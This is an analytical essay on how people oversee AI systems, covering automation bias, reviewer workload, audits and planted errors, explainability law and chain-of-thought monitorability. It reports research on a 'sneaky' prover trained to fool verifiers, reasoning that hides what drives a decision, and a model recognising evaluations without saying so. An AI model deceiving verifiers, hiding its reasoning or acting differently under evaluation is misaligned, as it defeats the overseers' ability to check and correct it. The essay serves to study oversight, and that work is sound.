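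The trial has clear limits. It used one task with invented data, the agent was instructed to take sides, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

The analysts may also have had good reason to trust the agent. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. So a person can leave most of the judgement calls to an agent and still produce sounder work.

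Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents different personas and had them analyse the same data. The agents often reached opposite conclusions, in line with their personas' beliefs. Yet 78% of their reports passed review by a majority of independent human experts. A reviewer may find no mistakes in such a report because its conclusion depends on a series of choices that are each reasonable.

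Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from automation bias either. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software. Six people are too few to establish a rule, but the result is a reason not to assume that the best experts need the least protection. The site also describes an experiment in which a manipulated asking price influenced estate agents' house valuations as strongly as students'. Most of the agents denied being influenced, while the students admitted it. The agents' denial resembles the analysts' silence about Claude, and it suggests that reviewers' own accounts are a poor guide to how much they relied on a system.

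### When people and AI do better together

Whether a reviewer improves on an AI system depends on the right answers she spoils as well as the errors she catches. Suppose the system is right with probability $a$. The reviewer corrects a share $c$ of its errors and wrongly overrides a share $w$ of its right answers. Their joint accuracy is

$$a + c(1-a) - wa,$$

which is higher than the system's own accuracy only if $c(1-a) > wa$. Take a reviewer who wrongly overrides 2% of right answers. If the system is 95% accurate, she has to correct more than 38% of its errors to be of any help. If it is 99% accurate, she makes the results worse even if she corrects every error. This treats all errors as equally bad, and often they are not. When a wrong override costs a few minutes and a missed error costs someone their income, many false alarms may be worth accepting.

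*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' $g$ = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g$ = −0.23). Hedges' $g$ expresses a difference in standard deviations.

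Two tasks from one set of experiments show how much the outcome can vary, even with the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI made 27 errors per hundred cases in both the bird task and the hotel review task. On the bird task, people and the AI together made only 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, a catch rate of 63% or more. On the hotel review task, they made 31 together, so people introduced more errors than they corrected.

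The same pattern held across the pooled experiments. The combination of person and AI beat either alone when the person was better than the AI ($g$ = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g$ = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that whether people can tell when to trust the AI depends on how good they are at the task themselves. If that is right, reviewers will tend to lose their value as AI systems overtake them, unless they have relevant information that the system lacks.

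Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and pool 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI ($g$ = −0.35).

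The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. The agents may also have misread some papers, and people checked only small samples of their work. Still, two largely separate bodies of evidence now show an effect in the same direction.

A finding that AI "improves performance" therefore may not show whether the person adds anything. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher with AI, even with a model that did worse than the typical person. But its measure of synergy compares the pair with the person alone. For oversight, it is more useful to compare the pair with the AI alone, because the AI would be working alone if there were no reviewer.

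How the work is divided also seems to matter. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, combinations also did better at creating content than at choosing between fixed options, where the person and the AI typically each make the whole decision and the person then picks between their answers. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the experiments differed in many other ways, so the division of work may not explain the better results.

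Reviewers may also do better if they find out when they were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies in the 2024 analysis. The typical participant had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and wasn't told which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave that feedback. When the AI explained its answers and participants got no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone ($g$ = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive ($g$ = 0.30), but its uncertainty range included zero.

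A plausible reason is that an explanation makes any answer more persuasive, and people need to see results before they can tell a good explanation from a bad one. No study in the set varied feedback on its own, so this remains a hypothesis. Feedback is easier to provide in a laboratory than at work. The caseworker at the benefits office could sign refusals for years without learning which were wrong, unless someone told her how the appeals turned out.

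## How can people oversee more work than they can read?

In most of those experiments, a person looked at every case, which someone running several AI agents at once can't do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the agents Anthropic's employees ran in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

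The weekly reading load varies widely between departments. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, puts it at 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research. The last figure is more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who set aside four hours a week for reading would get through just under 1% of the output.

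These figures are rough. 박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that the reading times assume 250 words a minute and that employees' hours are the headcount times 40. Nobody needs to read every line an agent produces, so the totals overstate the task, but checking a contract or a program takes longer than reading it. Anthropic makes the agents and has rebuilt its work around them, so most firms are probably not in this position yet.

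*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents were waiting for a person during 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions. The agents are also bad at showing which requests are urgent. An engineer quoted by Hochstein compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as if they had cut a finger. The waiting gives firms a reason to speed up approvals, which is easiest to do by reading less.

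### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more of a job a machine does, the less its operators practice and the less they know about the current state of the work. They are therefore least prepared when the machine fails and they have to take over.

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who approves an agent's work has fewer chances to look for evidence or weigh alternatives than one who does the work herself. A beginner who mostly approves may never learn the job. Developers often train models on people's feedback, which could make the problem worse. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals will favour confident, easily skimmed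 output, which encourages even less careful review.

One objection is that people learned to use search engines sensibly and will adapt to agents too. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Some of the evidence is users' own reports of losing concentration, and the effect on training is a hypothesis.

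### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

Colonoscopy allows a more direct test because the same doctors work both with and without AI. The software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared only the examinations done without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after.

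The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain the fall. The review found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in this way.

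A newer trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before, 31.5% during and 30.0% after. For the six experienced doctors, the odds of finding one afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. These results are consistent with a modest loss of skill, but probably not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

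Skill loss among doctors is therefore plausible but unproven. Colonoscopy may also be a weak test of whether relying on AI erodes skill, because the doctor still steers the camera and looks at the bowel herself. A programmer who hands over whole tasks gives up much more practice.

An organisation can also lose skill by hiring too few junior staff, even if its existing staff keep their skills. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the junior share of technical hires at Anthropic has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025. Managers now look for judgement and the ability to work independently, but Hochstein objects that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones.

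### When is it worth interrupting someone?

If attention is scarce, an agent should ask a person only when the question is worth more than it costs. Let $p$ be the chance that an action is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is, $c$ the reviewer's catch rate, and $k$ the cost of asking, including her time and the delay. Without a question, the expected loss is $pL$. With one, she stops a share $c$ of the wrong actions, so the expected loss falls to $(1-c)pL$, but someone has to pay $k$. Asking is worthwhile if

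$$pL > (1-c)pL + k, \quad \text{or more simply} \quad p\,c\,L > k.$$

Suppose an agent is about to make a payment that has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a wrong payment would lose £5,000. If a reviewer catches half of such errors, asking her to check the payment saves £25 on average, which covers 50 minutes of her time at £30 an hour. If she catches only 5%, it saves £2.50, which covers five minutes. So a firm that finds its reviewers catch very little should ask them fewer questions or find a better way to ask. Adding more approval steps is likely to waste their time.

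The simple rule leaves out the cost of stopping sound actions. If the reviewer stops 2% of them and each mistake costs £100, asking about this payment costs another £1.98 on average. At a 5% catch rate, that takes up most of the £2.50.

Each question can also make her less attentive to the others. For example, ten actions might have an expected loss of £50 each and forty others £2 each. If she reviews only the first ten and catches half of the errors, she prevents £250 of expected losses. If she reviews all fifty and her catch rate drops to 20%, she prevents only £116 and spends more time doing it.

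Someone also has to estimate $p$ and $L$. If the agent estimates $p$ itself, it won't ask about actions it is wrongly confident in. $L$ has to include harm to people outside the organisation, such as the claimant who loses his disability support, or the organisation will ask too rarely. Where a loss would be catastrophic or permanent, the average loss is a poor guide, and it may be better to forbid the action.

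People already apply a version of this rule informally. In a 2025 study of its staff, Anthropic found that engineers tended to delegate work that was low-stakes or easy to check. Most employees said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

### Ways to use less attention

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to support reviewers, drawn largely from research on automation and human-computer interaction. They propose these designs without testing them, and the evidence from other sources is uneven.

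| Design | What it improves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Review of plans instead of steps | Fewer questions, each easier to judge | Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, though nobody knows how many of the rejected plans were bad |
| Fixed limits enforced by software | A smaller possible loss | Follows from how the limits work, for the actions they cover |
| Sampled audits | Knowledge of common errors | Sampling theory; no trial with AI agents |
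| Planted errors | Knowledge of the catch rate | Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands shows that the method works |
| Independent information | A higher catch rate | Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow wrong scores |
| Practice without AI | Skill in later years | Indirect and mixed, from colonoscopy |

A person's approval of a plan means little if the agent then does something else. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that the agent would follow its plan. Software could compare each step with the approved plan and ask for approval again when they differ. The agent could also finish a unit of work and show the reviewer all the changes together, but this is suitable only if she can still undo them.

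Limits enforced by software don't depend on anyone's attention. If a firm's payment system refuses any payment above £500, the possible loss in the earlier example falls from £5,000 to £500, and asking a reviewer with a 50% catch rate is worth £2.50 instead of £25. The agent can then make most payments without asking. The firm also needs a limit on the total, since ten payments of £500 add up to the original loss. Such limits work well for amounts, recipients and file access. They are much less useful for judgements, because software can require a caseworker's signature before a benefits office issues a refusal but can't ensure that the refusal is fair.

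In a sampled audit, people closely read a random selection of finished work. If 1% of actions are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. If the auditor recognises only half of the errors she reads, her chance of finding at least one falls to about 78%. Audits are therefore good for finding recurring faults, such as a benefits system that ignores hospital letters. They are a poor defence against a single disastrous action, because the harm has usually happened by the time of the audit, and a sample of 300 from 10,000 actions has only a 3% chance of including that action. Auditors can raise that chance by sampling high-stakes actions more heavily.

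An organisation can plant errors in the work to estimate how often a reviewer catches mistakes, and so how far it can rely on her approval. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the organisation has to make sure they can't take effect. It also needs a fair number of them. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so it makes more sense to pool results across a team than to rank individuals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start aiming for a good score instead of a careful review.

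The reviewer can use independent information to check the agent's work. For the caseworker in the benefits office, this would be the claimant's file, including the hospital letter. The agent's own summary of the file would not be independent, because the agent could leave out the letter for the same reason it ignored the letter in its recommendation.

A reviewer can also write down her own view before she sees the agent's. This should make her less likely to start from the agent's answer. She may still abandon her own view, as many analysts in the Claude Code trial did, but the written record would at least show that she switched. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI, so a firm that sells such a system may lose customers to one that doesn't.

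Regular practice without AI is meant to preserve the skill that all the other forms of review depend on, but the Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that it does. After the doctors got the software, they still did 47% of examinations (648 of 1,382) without it. If the fall in detection was a real loss of skill, working unaided almost half the time did not prevent it. Practice may need to include feedback on what the person missed. Practice also slows output, so a busy firm will be tempted to cut it.

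### Who checks an automated reviewer?

An automated reviewer can check every action without fatigue. Anthropic's classifier stopped 89% of dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. Automated reviewers may be most useful for choosing which actions people review. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and that a classifier flags 89 of those along with 1% of the safe ones. A person then has 188 actions to review instead of 10,000, and 47% of them are harmful instead of 1%. But the other 11 harmful actions go through without anyone looking at them.

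A second classifier with the same catch rate would miss about one of those 11 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If both came from the same model or the same training examples, it might miss all 11. Adding automated reviewers therefore does little good unless they make different mistakes, and someone has to measure whether they do.

People can do that measuring, because checking a classifier that reviews actions takes much less reading than checking every action. They can plant errors to estimate how many it misses, and audit a sample of the actions it allowed. Experts with enough time and the full file can judge a few hundred cases far more carefully than a hurried employee can judge thousands. The people checking the classifier shouldn't depend on it for their information or gain from its approvals.

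This only works if people can recognise a mistake when they have time to look. They can usually spot a wrong payment, but a choice between two defensible statistical methods may have no right answer to compare with, and the experts may have taken their views from the same AI model. An organisation then has to rely more on later results, such as how many refusals an appeal tribunal overturns. Those results arrive slowly and leave out people who never appeal.

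Hochstein reports that some Anthropic employees have already started to delegate review, using an agent to sort requests from other agents or to check another agent's output. The share of interactive sessions spent on this and other agent management rose from 10% to 22%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. This figure measures effort, so a firm would still need to plant errors or run audits to find out how many mistakes the new arrangements catch.

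## What would it mean to require that AI decisions be understandable?

Planted errors and audits can show how often an AI system goes wrong, but a person it turns down also wants to know why. Understandability is how well someone affected by a decision, or responsible for it, can follow, predict and contest it. Kulveit and colleagues want high standards of understandability, but they don't say what these would require or how to test whether a system meets them.

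### Four standards for one refused loan

Suppose a self-employed plumber asks a bank for €12,000 to replace his van, and the bank's AI system refuses. He earned nothing for three months last winter because he had broken his wrist, and the system treats such a gap as a sign of unstable income. The table lists four standards the bank could aim for, from least to most demanding.

| Standard | What it requires | In the plumber's case | A possible test |
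|---|---|---|---|
| Record | An account of what the system did | The bank keeps his data, the model version, the score and the time | An investigator reconstructs the refusal |
| Reasons | The main grounds for one decision | He learns that the three-month gap tipped the decision | The bank removes the gap from the data and runs the system again |
| Prediction and challenge | Enough grasp to foresee and contest the next decision | He knows when the gap will stop counting and what evidence would excuse it | People see new applications and predict the system's answers |
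| Independence | Enough grasp to run the institution without AI | Loan officers can assess him themselves | The bank switches the system off for a week |

The record mainly helps investigators. A model version and a score mean nothing to the plumber, but without them nobody could later establish what happened. Specific reasons help him more, whereas a vague one such as "insufficient creditworthiness" only restates the refusal.

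To predict the next decision, he has to know something about the rule, such as the fact that the system looks at the past twelve months. To contest a decision, he also has to know that the bank makes exceptions for illness and accepts a hospital letter as proof.

Independence is a standard for the bank, which can meet it while failing the others. Excellent loan officers could still send out refusals without explaining them. But if nobody at the bank can judge a loan without the system, the people who handle the plumber's appeal can only ask the system again.

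### What the law requires

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring for loans as a high-risk use. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, which provides much of the record. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must include the system's accuracy, its known limitations and the measures for human oversight. All of this information goes to the bank, not the plumber. For credit scoring, these duties, like those in Article 14, have been postponed to December 2027.

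The plumber's own right comes from the GDPR. If the refusal counts as an automated decision under Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) entitles him to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was owed a better explanation, but Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling because they thought the agency had told her enough.

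The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The bank could similarly tell the plumber that it would have approved the loan if not for the three-month gap.

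Such an answer gives him a reason and some help in predicting the next decision, but the bank can choose which reason to give, because several different changes might each have reversed the refusal. It could truthfully say that he needed another €400 of income a month and never mention the gap, which he could have explained with a hospital letter.

A short explanation is also hard to verify. The Viennese court's expert wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the value it gave to each factor, and the scores the same rule had produced over the surrounding year. The CJEU did not give the customer a right to all of that, but national law can't simply exclude trade secrets from her right to an explanation. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer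 may see. The customer can then receive an explanation she can follow, while an official with the full details can check it.

If a loan officer makes the final decision with the system's help, the refusal may fall outside Article 22. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. It lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, so the right still applies when a human makes the final decision.

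Article 86 applies only to the high-risk uses in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure, and only where no other EU law provides the right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on automated decisions, argues that the article may therefore add little in practice. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, says the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would come close to the standard of prediction and challenge. None of these provisions requires the bank to remain able to lend without the system.

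### Do explanations improve decisions or only raise trust?

Most experiments on explanations study the person who receives an AI system's advice, such as a loan officer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants either judged whether reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation.

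People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but the explanations did not improve results further. They made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. This may be why some earlier studies found that explanations helped. If an AI is more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often raises their score, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes.

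Experiments with language models have found much the same. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 308 people and found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

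The coin-flip trial fits this pattern, since most analysts repeated their agent's arguments. The studies that Berger and colleagues re-examined also fit it, since explanations without feedback did poorly in them.

Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. In difficult mazes, people followed wrong advice less often if the AI also marked its route, because they could see where the route ran through a wall. Similarly, a loan officer who is told that an applicant had no income from January to March can check a bank statement, but one who is told that the applicant's profile resembles those of people who default has nothing to look up.

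These results are a poor guide to how explanations help the plumber himself. He knows about his broken wrist, and with a specific reason he can tell what the bank has misunderstood. An explanation that doesn't make the loan officer more accurate could still lead the plumber to send the letter that changes the decision. To measure this, researchers would have to follow refused applicants and count how many wrong refusals each kind of explanation helped to overturn.

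### Training models to be easier to check

Developers can also train a model to produce work that others can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, judges whether they are correct. Training goes round a loop:

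1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns a reward for wrong solutions that fool the verifier.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones.

The idea is that a solution a weak but experienced verifier can follow should also be easier for people to follow. As training went on, people with limited time did become more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. Solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer became harder for people to judge.

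The legible model's accuracy improved roughly half as much as that of a model trained for correct answers alone. The method also produced a sneaky prover whose wrong solutions people found increasingly hard to catch, so a developer has to keep that model out of use. The training also depends on known answers, which a bank doesn't have for the plumber because nobody knows whether he would have repaid a loan he never got.

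A newer method doesn't need known answers. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe rewarding a model based on how much its written reasoning reduces uncertainty about what its output will be. They and their colleagues tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, for example through training that compressed it, and monitoring improved in all three. But reasoning that perfectly predicts a refusal can still be too hard for the plumber to understand, or can show that the refusal followed a bad rule. The method therefore helps more with checking what a model is doing than with justifying it.

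### Reading a model's own reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the bank's system is a language model, this text may leave out what caused it to refuse the plumber, so giving the plumber the text may not meet the CJEU's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied".

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described this limitation as reassuring, because a model that can't easily control what it writes in its reasoning will find it harder to hide something there. By November, however, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Their paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, also from OpenAI, studied how well models solve problems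 without written reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at solving problems without writing out the steps. Later training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, could increase their control over what they wrote. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect.

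The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view from its own tests of models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring models possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Because AISI and OpenAI used different tests, their agreement is fairly strong evidence of the trend, but a bank can't learn from it how often the reasoning behind an ordinary loan decision is misleading.

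Interpretability researchers instead study the model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe those numbers in words and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. A description that leaves out too much makes the reconstruction worse. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as an evaluation but didn't mention this in its output. Because the training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

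Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to understand fully how models work. It now concentrates on safety work likely to produce results within 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that more of a model's thinking may take place outside its written reasoning. Tools that turn internal activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move away from full reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier. A legal standard that required complete knowledge of how a model works would therefore require something that two leading teams no longer treat as their main goal.

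The bank can test a stated reason without reading any of this. It can remove the three-month gap from the plumber's data, change nothing else and run the system again. If the system's answers vary from run to run, the bank can run each version many times. An approval rate that rises from 5% to 90% would be good evidence that the gap mattered. The test works only for items that someone thinks to change, and it can't show whether the gap should have mattered.

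### Proofs that people have not yet understood

Mathematics now has results that computers have checked but people do not yet understand. In November 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas are almost the same, except that the permanent's has no minus signs. The determinant can be calculated quickly, but Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that any method of calculating the permanent using only addition and multiplication needs a number of steps that grows faster than every polynomial in the size of the table.

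Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP is 70 pages long, and its version for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, runs to about 73,000 lines. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the proof before any human mathematician had checked it. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis a few days earlier came with 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Reading them at one line per second, without sleeping, would take about 200 days.

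People can rely on the theorem without reading all those lines, but they do have to read the formal statement and its definitions. As 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) points out, Lean cannot check whether the statement is the one that mathematicians meant. A proof of the wrong statement would pass just as easily. Reading the statement is manageable because it is far shorter than the proof.

Checking the proof settles whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to use the method on another problem also has to understand why it works. In the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布"VP≠VNP"问题证明* (张, 2026), the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur says that the advance goes far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques, but that more research is needed to learn how widely it applies.

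### Is checking enough for a loan or a court case?

Lean can check a proof because mathematicians have agreed on exact definitions and rules of inference, and the proof depends on no facts outside them. A few parts of administration come close to this. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) translated the rules for French family benefits into Catala, their programming language for writing laws as code, and found a bug in the official software. A bank could also use software to prove that its system calculates interest correctly or never reads an applicant's religion.

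No such program can check whether a broken wrist should excuse three months without income. The bank's policy may refer to "stable earnings" without defining them, and the plumber's file may be wrong. Someone could write a precise rule and have a computer confirm that the system follows it, but people would still have to decide whether the rule was right. That is a short task in mathematics, but in law the parties are often arguing about which rule is right.

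Courts also need to give reasons, even when their decisions are correct, so that other people can tell how the courts will probably treat them and a higher court has something to review. If an AI system decided every case correctly but gave no reasons, a landlord would know who had won a dispute over a lease but not how to write the next lease.

### Paying for understanding or testing outcomes

The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), defends relying on tested accuracy. Doctors prescribe some medicines without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they do. If a less understandable system makes fewer mistakes, requiring the understandable one harms the people the more accurate system would have helped. On this view, the bank should publish its error rates, including those for different groups of applicants, and regulators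 should worry less about how the system reaches its answers.

Loans are a difficult case for this approach. The bank finds out whether the people it approves repay, but not whether those it refuses would have. A system that wrongly refuses every tradesman with a past injury could still have an excellent record on the loans it makes. The bank could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay, but it would have to accept some losses. In a disability claim or a custody dispute, people may not even agree on what a good outcome is.

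Requiring understandable decisions may also sacrifice less accuracy than London assumes. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), argues that on orderly data with meaningful categories, such as a credit file, simple models that people can read are often about as accurate as opaque ones. Where that holds, the bank loses little by using a simple model. The loss of accuracy is more likely to be substantial for a language model that bases its decisions on letters, accounts and contracts, as it was in the legibility experiment.

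If a readable system is less accurate than an opaque one, successful appeals can make up for the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the opaque system makes 800 errors in 10,000 loan applications and the readable one makes 900. Half of each system's errors are wrong refusals, and nobody appeals against a loan they should not have received. If applicants overturn 10% of the opaque system's wrong refusals, 760 errors remain. The readable system ends up with fewer errors if applicants overturn more than 140 of its 450 wrong refusals, or about 31%. A bank could measure whether clear reasons have so large an effect, though it would also have to count appeals that succeed when they should fail.

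Outcome tests also show only how a system performs under the test conditions. If a pandemic closed building sites for three months, a lending system with a good record could start refusing thousands of sound borrowers at once. A manager who knew how the system treats gaps in income could foresee this and change the rule before the refusals went out.

The bank has limited reason to pay for such understanding, because much of the benefit goes to applicants and the public. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in AI capabilities must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise the systems. That would be too strict as a rule for every use of AI. When a system sorts photographs or predicts tomorrow's electricity demand, people can soon compare its results with the facts, so they can rely mostly on outcome tests. The case for paying is stronger when a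 decision seriously affects someone and no later event will reveal whether it was right, as with the refused loan. In such cases, checkable reasons and a practical way to contest them are a sensible minimum.

Independence is expensive because the bank must keep paying staff to practise work that the system may do better. Outcome tests can't detect the loss of this ability, since a bank whose system works well every day gets the same results whether or not its staff could replace it. Regulators could limit the requirement to institutions that people can't do without, such as courts, benefits offices and major lenders, and have them handle a sample of new cases with the system switched off.

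## Can a delegate learn what a person wants without changing it?

A good explanation helps the plumber deal with the bank's system, but a system acting for him would first have to find out what he wants. The tenant's delegate also has to find out what she wants. She has given it a rent limit and a preferred term, but it has to bargain and vote for her on much more than that.

### Where the delegate's picture comes from

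Her instructions are the most direct source, but they don't cover everything, such as whether she would give up her parking space for £40 off the rent. An interview covers more, though nobody can foresee every question that will come up.

Many assistants also store what a user has told them, and stored statements go out of date. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order fast food. The assistant remembers the first request accurately, but that doesn't settle which request it should obey.

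Past behaviour is plentiful and hard to interpret. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual assumption, which is that people tend to choose what they value more, with some randomness:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,U(c)\big).$$

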